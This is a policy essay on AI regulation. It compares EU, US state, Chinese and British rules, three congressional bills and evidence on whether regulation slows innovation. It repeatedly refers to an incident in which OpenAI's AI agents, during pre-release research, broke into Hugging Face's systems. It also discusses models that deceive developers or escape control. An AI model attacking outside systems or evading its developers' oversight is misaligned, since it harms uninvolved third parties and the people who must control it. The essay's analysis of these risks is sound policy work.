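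The Act's duties for models apply regardless of how the models are used. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The term covers serious effects on public health, security and fundamental rights, so it is much broader than existential risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026. The amendment did not postpone the duties, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

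Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market, although a recall would accomplish little once people had downloaded the weights. Developers don't need permission to release a model. The Act exempts military systems entirely, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they assess models during development too, but signing is voluntary and Meta refused.

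Europe has delayed its main protection against biased decisions and kept its rules on the most powerful models, which is roughly what critics of the extinction debate would have feared. But the motive seems to have been different, since the delay came from complaints that companies and standards bodies weren't ready. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or images of child abuse. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That was eleven months after Grok flooded X with such images.

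### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also give the state's emergency office summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models that only their own staff use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

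The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
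- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below anything that would threaten humanity, but it counts only a narrow range of causes. If a chatbot contributed to sixty separate suicides, the deaths would not count, because they were not a single incident. The slow damage to institutions that Kasirzadeh describes would not count either.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt when agents broke into Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met that test.

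New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier law and that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

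Neither California nor New York can use these laws to stop a training run or block a release. Their attorneys general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002% of that revenue. The maximum European penalty for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

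Counting computing operations also has a weakness, because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less computing, so a dangerous model may fall below an unchanged legal threshold.

### Older laws and automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The legislature postponed it to June 2026. Musk's xAI then sued to block it, the federal Justice Department joined the suit, and in May the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people when software influences an important decision, explain a bad result and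 offer a human review. This would help an applicant who suspects an error, but it would do much less for one who was treated worse than other people, because an explanation of one decision doesn't show how the software treated other applicants.

General discrimination law already covers these decisions across the United States. Employers can be liable for a hiring method that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even when an algorithm made the decision. But in April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent. Biased software seldom leaves evidence of intent, so this removed much of the federal enforcement that mattered most for AI.

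Private suits can fill part of the gap, though few people will bring them. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, then sued Workday, whose software screens applicants. In 2025 a judge let him seek out other older applicants to join his age discrimination claim.

New York City shows how little a specific rule may add. Since 2023 the city has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Its enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

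Consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead customers, and the states suing OpenAI rely on it. Product liability law covers defective products, and the judge in the Character.AI case was willing to treat a chatbot app as one. A new European directive will make this clearer by treating software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a defect caused the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which could help a family in the Raines' position. It does not cover discrimination, and like any form of liability, it offers no remedy for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

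### China and Britain

China comes closer than the United States to licensing AI. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and the regulator can keep the service off the market. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules do not apply to models that a developer keeps for its own research, so they would not cover an accident inside a laboratory, and the European rules have largely the same gap.

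Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply their own rules in areas such as data protection and online safety, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. The institute may know more than any other government body about what those models can do, but it has no power to block them.

### Will Congress override the states?

Trump could not cancel state laws by executive order, since only Congress or a court can do that. Congress has considered several versions of an override without passing any. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main bargain as federal rules in exchange for a three-year override. The override would have applied only to state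 laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. So it threatened laws like SB 53 but not most laws on hiring and deepfakes. Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.

In July the two representatives introduced the parts about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, points out that this took only seven weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. By December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none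 of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift.

The federal override of state AI laws could easily return. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to pass a law over his veto. If they don't have the votes, ending the state laws is the most valuable concession they could offer him.

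### When is a company's safety promise binding?

Several AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In most of the world these frameworks are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own when it becomes inconvenient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement such frameworks.

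SB 53 makes the promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but probably not for making the framework vaguer if it publishes its reasons for the change. The law therefore discourages lying more than risk-taking, and it might even lead cautious lawyers to remove the most specific commitments.

The federal government has also relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as continued self-regulation. On December 3 they agreed with the White House on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026)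 reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that control standards and board reviews will follow in January. But the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting Semafor.

Some politicians prefer to leave AI safety to the companies. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on two television programs in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. But three days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to set government standards, require independent audits and keep strong state laws in place. The signers included the Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media, which mostly campaigns on children's safety.

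### Is the larger gap in present harms or catastrophic risk?

The main rules for six harms compare as follows:

| Harm | Main rules | Who enforces them | When they apply | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring or lending | Discrimination law; EU high-risk duties | Agencies, courts, EU national regulators | Mostly after harm; EU duties from December 2027 | Victims seldom know, and few agencies look |
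| Chatbot encourages self-harm | Consumer protection and product liability; California's companion chatbot law | Attorneys general and families | Mostly after harm | Cause is hard to prove, and few rules require tests of long conversations |
| Fake sexual images | US Take It Down Act; new EU ban | US Federal Trade Commission, EU national regulators | US removal duty after publication; EU ban before release | Saved copies, and no general US rule for the tools |
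| AI-supported strike on civilians | Laws of war | Mainly the armed forces themselves | Before and after a strike | Weak outside enforcement |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Weapons laws; EU model duties; state frontier laws | Police, EU AI Office, state attorneys general | Partly before release | No general US power to block a model, and no way to recall open weights |
| Loss of control inside a company | State frontier laws; parts of the EU code | State attorneys general, EU AI Office | Mostly reports and published plans | No permission needed for training or internal use |

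Congress has been slow to legislate against AI's immediate harms as well as catastrophic ones. In December 2025, the Take It Down Act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of federal AI bills. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The firm's August 2026 edition still listed a bill against using AI impersonation for fraud as introduced.

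The law covers catastrophic risk less than it covers the harms AI already causes. A rule usually exists for those harms, but enforcement fails when nobody detects the violation, nobody can prove the cause, or an agency doesn't use its power to act. For loss of control, most American law consists of duties to write plans and report events. No federal law gives officials a general power to halt a dangerous training run or keep an unreleased model off the internet. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two models only barred foreign nationals from using them.

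The number of laws is a poor measure of protection, however. A rejected applicant in Texas has a legal right not to be discriminated against, but almost no way to find out whether software violated that right. Many more people are in that position today than have been harmed by an AI system escaping control. In Europe, the law currently does more to address catastrophic risk than harms like discrimination, because the duties on AI models already apply and those for high-risk systems do not.

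The two gaps also need different remedies. A government could do a lot about biased decisions this year, without a new statute, by giving its regulators more staff and telling them to test hiring and lending software. More staff would not help with a dangerous training run, because no agency has the authority to stop one. Regulators who investigate a hiring tool late can still get some victims compensated, but a government needs the power to stop a dangerous model before one appears.

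### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and at what stage. The Hugging Face incident is a useful check on each proposal because OpenAI had not released the model behind most of that attack.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It would have independent organizations evaluate the models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Obernolte, who helped write the July version, had not formally joined the revised one by early December.

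Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the government's review is less voluntary in practice than its wording implies. Licensing would strongly protect against the release of public models that help people make weapons, but on its own it would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also favors independent monitors inside the companies, who could have noticed the agents sooner.

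The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to covering that case. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require human oversight of AI research. The bill also includes civil penalties and would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

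Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three but see its timetable as the biggest problem. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, those parts would start around the end of 2028. By then, the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced human researchers.

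Testing capacity also limits all these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for tests before release, warned that such a requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It suggested that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favors the SAFE AI approach, if Congress funds it.

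None of the three bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. The three bills would also do little about most present harms. For example, a company could comply with all of them and still sell a biased résumé filter.

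### Amodei's speed limit and the employees' letter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and proposes principles for a law. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. His most novel idea is to limit how quickly AI can help build better AI. Once a company had a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

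A 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year. If each carried a 1% risk of permanent loss of control, the cumulative risk would reach 39% after more than twelve years, compared with about four years if a new generation arrived every month. The wait would make each generation safer only if people used it to test the model and were willing to act on the results. Someone would have to define "much stronger", since a company could otherwise avoid the wait through a series of small improvements, each just below that threshold. An American law would also not bind Chinese developers.

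The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Its signers include chief executives and chief scientists, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed. The office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to the letter. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. It would set no limits, but a regulator would need such measurements to enforce Amodei's speed limit.

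### Would the rules favor large companies?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. The left is suspicious too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation as long as Anthropic and OpenAI don't design it.

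Critics who warn of regulatory capture make two arguments, which call for opposite remedies. One is that large companies want strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. A $5 million audit is a trivial expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Legislators have tried to prevent this with thresholds. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promoted the July FRONTIER Act as sparing smaller innovators by tying coverage to large spending on AI research. Thresholds protect a start-up while it is small, but it takes on the compliance costs just as it becomes a serious competitor. Estimating those costs requires evidence on regulation in general.

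This version of the charge doesn't fit the speed limit well. A rule that makes a company wait before using its best model for research holds back the company with the best model the most, and slower rivals could use the time to catch up. The rule would favor the leaders only if officials applied it loosely to them, or if it came with restrictions on open-weight models, which smaller developers often build on.

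In the other version, companies ask for regulation to get a weak law that prevents a stronger one, and there is better evidence for this. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Amodei's November plan, which includes a power to block training, is considerably stronger than the draft as Hashim describes it. Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or it may be asking for strong rules in public while accepting weaker ones in private.

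Legislators can adopt the useful parts of the plan without settling that question, and leave the drafting, testing and choice of auditors to people who aren't paid by AI companies. That won't be easy, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

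## What is lost when AI development is restrained?

A rule that delays an AI system also delays any good the system would have done, and nobody reports that loss to an incident database. If a woman's cancer goes unnoticed because better software reached her hospital two years late, she will probably never learn that the delay was the cause. Supporters of light regulation think governments overlook such losses, and their best arguments don't depend on AI being harmless.

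### Freedom as a right

People usually defend the freedom to develop AI by pointing to its benefits, but some also regard it as a right. If it is one, researchers don't have to show that their work is useful before they do it, and a government that restricts them must give them a good reason, even if the work would have produced nothing useful.

Freedom of inquiry protects people who ask questions and publish what they find, but it has never covered every research method. Medical researchers, for example, need the consent of the people they experiment on. Most AI experiments affect nobody outside the laboratory, so the case for leaving them alone is strong. However, during one experiment OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

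Freedom of expression covers some computer code. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how courts and the government eventually rolled back these restrictions, and how encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, everyone would have been less secure.

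It is less clear that a model's weights are expression. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and a person can use them without understanding them. A 1995 bill suggests one way to draw the line. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar rule for AI would protect nearly every developer of open-weight models, including one whose model a terrorist later used.

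Freedom of enterprise is the weakest of these rights, since governments already license pilots, pharmacists and banks. Even so, a ban on releasing a model burdens a company for what other people might do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor list this as one of three features that make a government action "extraordinary", along with restricting people before any harm has appeared and bypassing normal lawmaking. They think each added feature calls for a stronger justification. Their objection to burdening companies for other people's actions is a good one for misuse, but it is much weaker for loss of control, where the company's own system does the damage.

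### Why permit new technology by default?

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has worked for free-market research groups, makes the best-known case for valuing freedom because of the benefits it brings. Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear, and that anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it. Under a strict precautionary principle, developers would have to prove that a product is harmless before selling it, which is often impossible without letting people use it.

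Thierer borrows much of this from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticized the wish for "trial without error". People learn to make things safer partly by getting them wrong, so a society that forbids mistakes learns slowly and keeps its old dangers for longer. Officials can't foresee most of an invention's uses and faults, or the ways people will adapt to it. Thierer expects courts, social pressure and education to handle most problems better than advance rules would.

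Thierer does accept that precaution may be justified against harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", and gives government restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas as examples. Elsewhere he adds that the harm should be highly probable. An AI takeover would be catastrophic and irreversible, but experts disagree about whether it is likely or near, and Thierer doesn't explain what to do when a harm meets only some of his criteria. His uranium example suggests that a high probability isn't always necessary. Few people who wanted to own uranium would build a bomb, but the damage one of them could do is enough to justify the restriction.

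Thierer applied the same default to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He accepted that some uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police, may need precaution. He rejected pauses as futile because countries would not give up abilities their adversaries were developing. He also warned that halting progress could endanger people by depriving them of technology that protects them.

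In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) models the argument about learning. He assumes that a government can discover whether AI is harmful only by letting people use it. Suppose one use of AI brings a benefit of 1 each year, and there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 each year. The expected result of the first year is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a cautious government might forbid it. But people learn in the first year whether the use is harmful, and they stop if it is. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case they gain another 1 in the second year. The expected total over both years is −0.2 + 0.7, or 0.5, so allowing the use is the better choice.

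If people can't stop, there is a 30% chance of a second year with a net loss of 3, which lowers the expected total from 0.5 to −0.4. Gans accepts that irreversibility weakens the case for speed. The case also weakens if laboratories can find the harm without wide use, as other economists assume.

People learn about AI's harms both by using it and by testing it before release. Nobody could have discovered everything chatbots do to lonely teenagers without long conversations between chatbots and real people. But companies can test whether a model helps with weapons, or attacks computers it should leave alone, before anyone outside the company has access to it. Learning by use also harms some people in the first year, while most of the benefits go to later users. Permissionless innovation therefore needs a liability system that compensates the people harmed, and that system often fails when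 they can't tell that software harmed them.

### What would delay have cost?

AI-supported mammography is one of the best-tested benefits of AI. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read either by radiologists working with AI or by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could have been chance. In earlier interim results, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

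In earlier results from the same trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. At those rates, a country that screens two million women a year would miss roughly 2,800 more cancers in each year that it delayed using the software. Not all of those women would be harmed, because doctors would find many of the cancers later, while they were still treatable, and some would never have caused symptoms. The trial didn't measure deaths, so nobody can yet estimate how many lives would be lost to the delay.

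AI has also clearly improved hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that, through early September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the center's official ones. If a law had kept the model out of use for a season, people on the coast would have had about a day less to prepare after receiving an equally accurate forecast.

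Rules on frontier models would probably not have delayed either system. The mammography software does little besides read X-rays, and the weather models are also specialized, and small by the standards of frontier AI. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, took about four weeks to train on 32 chips. Even if those chips had run at full speed the whole time, they would have done about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the European threshold for models with systemic risk and one five-thousandth of California's.

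Rules on particular uses are much more likely than laws on frontier models to delay products such as the mammography system, because officials worry most about mistakes in hospitals. This is a problem for a popular argument against laws on frontier models. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing law, with some changes, is adequate, and that governments should regulate AI by its applications because "There is no 'one' AI". That approach suits hiring software, but it would regulate the mammography system and leave out the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model had no application when it did the damage.

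Testing delayed the benefit of AI in mammography more than any AI law did. The researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, then had to wait two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. Hospitals could have bought the software sooner without waiting for the trial, but they wouldn't have known whether it worked.

These two systems can't show what would be lost under a future frontier rule, because more of the benefits now come from general-purpose models. Such models have helped defenders repair software and mathematicians prove new results. The loss depends on the kind of delay. If every new model spends three months in testing before release while development continues, each benefit arrives three months late. If a rule halves the speed of development, a medicine that was two years away arrives two years late, and one that was ten years away arrives ten years late.

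### Does regulation reduce innovation?

The strongest evidence that law can suppress useful inventions comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and still had money. Suppliers concluded that selling materials for any implant was too risky, and many withdrew from the market.

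Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about 35% relative to the others, and valuable inventions declined as well as trivial ones. Foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, were affected much less, which suggests that the shortage of materials mattered more than any loss of confidence in implants. Congress protected the suppliers from most such lawsuits in 1998, and implant patents recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

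They see a parallel with AI, where many small companies build products on models from a few large suppliers. If OpenAI had to pay for every injury caused by a medical start-up that used its model, it might refuse to serve medical start-ups. This is a good argument against making model developers liable for everything their customers do, but it gives little reason not to make them test their own models.

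Other studies by the same economists found that liability can also encourage invention. According to a Cato Institute research brief, patents on medical instruments were about 14% lower in American states that capped damages for pain and suffering. This is likely because doctors who risk losing a lawsuit buy safer equipment, which gives companies more reason to invent it.

Lawsuits also had mixed effects on the companies sued. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 medical device companies over 25 years. Companies facing major lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories, typically for seven years. The decline ended soon after the lawsuits did and didn't spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting didn't fall. Devices introduced afterwards had fewer and less serious reported problems. Seven years would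 be a very long time for an AI company to hold back a product.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is closer to AI because it governs the data that many systems learn from. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Some of these apps were surely no great loss, but the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. European apps also became less intrusive, which was the law's purpose.

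The effect on AI itself seems smaller. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared countries covered by the GDPR with others before and after the law was announced. A business group's summary of the study, the Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, puts the relative fall in AI patents at 10.8%. After the law took effect, the number of European technology deals led by American investors also fell by about 21% relative to deals in the United States, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment*.

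The law also changed what people invented. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) describes a study of patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Companies with more business in Europe applied for more patents on AI methods that need little data and fewer on methods that need a lot. A rule that rewarded reliable monitoring of AI agents might redirect research in the same way, although the European law also reduced AI patenting overall.

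*Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review, finds serious flaws in some of the best-known studies but still concludes that the GDPR has significantly reduced innovation in Europe. This is a serious warning about the EU's duties on high-risk AI, which will also apply to many companies, including small ones. It is weaker evidence about rules for frontier AI, because a privacy law covers almost any business with customers, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very rich developers. Patents are also an imperfect measure of AI progress, since companies can keep their best methods secret.

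Some rules have helped new products by making investors or customers trust them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Britain's financial regulator, which lets selected companies test new products under supervision. Companies in the scheme raised 15% more money, though the regulator may have picked ones that were already promising. American drug approvals show how much a regulator's resources matter. After Congress made drug companies pay fees to help fund reviews, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 in the most recent period.

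Medical device regulation is another possible model for AI. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that manufacturers should not face product liability suits under state law over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Galasso and Luo found that suits over those devices then declined, as did the loss of new products associated with such suits. An AI company might accept demanding tests in exchange for similar protection, but the tests would have to be good, because injured people would lose much of their chance to sue.

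### Do rules entrench large companies?

Both bodies of evidence suggest that large companies cope better than smaller ones. When suppliers abandoned implants, patenting fell less at the six largest device companies than at others. *Data-Biased Innovation*, a study of AI patents, finds that the GDPR appears to have strengthened the position of established companies. Abiri, who generally favors regulation, cites a survey in which 90% of small American banks reported higher compliance costs after the financial reforms of 2010. Many of those banks stopped offering some kinds of loans.

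Regulation usually burdens small companies more because it imposes a fixed cost, such as an audit, that takes a much larger share of their revenue. Legislators could exempt small companies or have the government pay for the tests. Government testing would suit frontier AI, where there are few models to test, but the government would have to spend far more to cover the thousands of companies that sell hiring or lending software.

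Leaving AI unregulated won't preserve much competition at the frontier, because the cost of chips and electricity already keeps nearly everyone out. A ban on open weights would hurt companies that build on other people's models more than an audit rule would, since they would have to rent models from the few developers they hope to compete with.

### Does regulation give the state too much power?

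Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials will need ever more power to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Licensing the leading companies won't be enough once open-weight models catch up, so the government would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps ordinary paid access. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask supporters of strong intervention to specify where they would stop.

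An administration could use a licensing system to punish an AI company it disliked, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives reason to worry about this. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

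However, the Pentagon didn't need an AI licensing law to act against Anthropic. Officials already have broad powers over trade, procurement and national security, and in an emergency they will use whatever powers they have. A statute could limit those powers by listing the evidence that justifies blocking a model, setting a deadline for the decision and giving the company a quick appeal. Even then, an official could do a lot of damage through delay, because a company might win in court only after its model had been blocked for a year.

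Restrictions haven't always grown over time. Courts and officials abandoned the controls on encryption, and the American government relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as the evidence improved. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about a permanent expansion of FBI surveillance. Restrictions would be more likely to be relaxed or dropped if they expired unless the legislature renewed them.

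### Would a rival country take the lead?

The most influential objection to restraint in American politics is that it would help China get ahead. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Even someone who considers AI extremely dangerous can accept this argument, and may be all the more anxious to keep an authoritarian government from having the best systems.

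Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three doubtful assumptions: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that the lead adds more security than the lack of rules takes away.

Abiri's best evidence is about whether a lead in AI lasts. In January 2024 the top American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7%, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Ideas spread through published research, open models and people who change jobs. China also has its own rules, and Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

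Those figures are almost two years old, and progress has sped up since. Narayanan and Kapoor still judged in May 2026 that rivals could match frontier abilities within months, so the general point seems to hold. But a lead of a few months may matter more than it used to. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive strategic benefits. And if AI can greatly speed up the development of better AI, a short lead could grow instead of shrinking.

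The claim that rules barely slow development is weaker. Much of the support concerns cars, banks and medicines, and one item is a survey of investors in digital assets, which are mostly cryptocurrencies. Abiri does cite work that attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to its capital markets, bankruptcy law and immigration policy. That may be correct, but the GDPR studies suggest that regulation also played a part.

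A small lead can strengthen the case for haste. If China is six months behind and its companies don't wait, a rule that adds 90 days between generations of AI could use up the whole American lead after two generations. A rule that adds a month of testing before public release doesn't threaten that lead, especially if the company can keep developing in the meantime. Competition with China is a fairly strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against tests, incident reports and better security. Security rules may even protect the lead by making it harder for a rival to steal a model's weights instead of building its own model.

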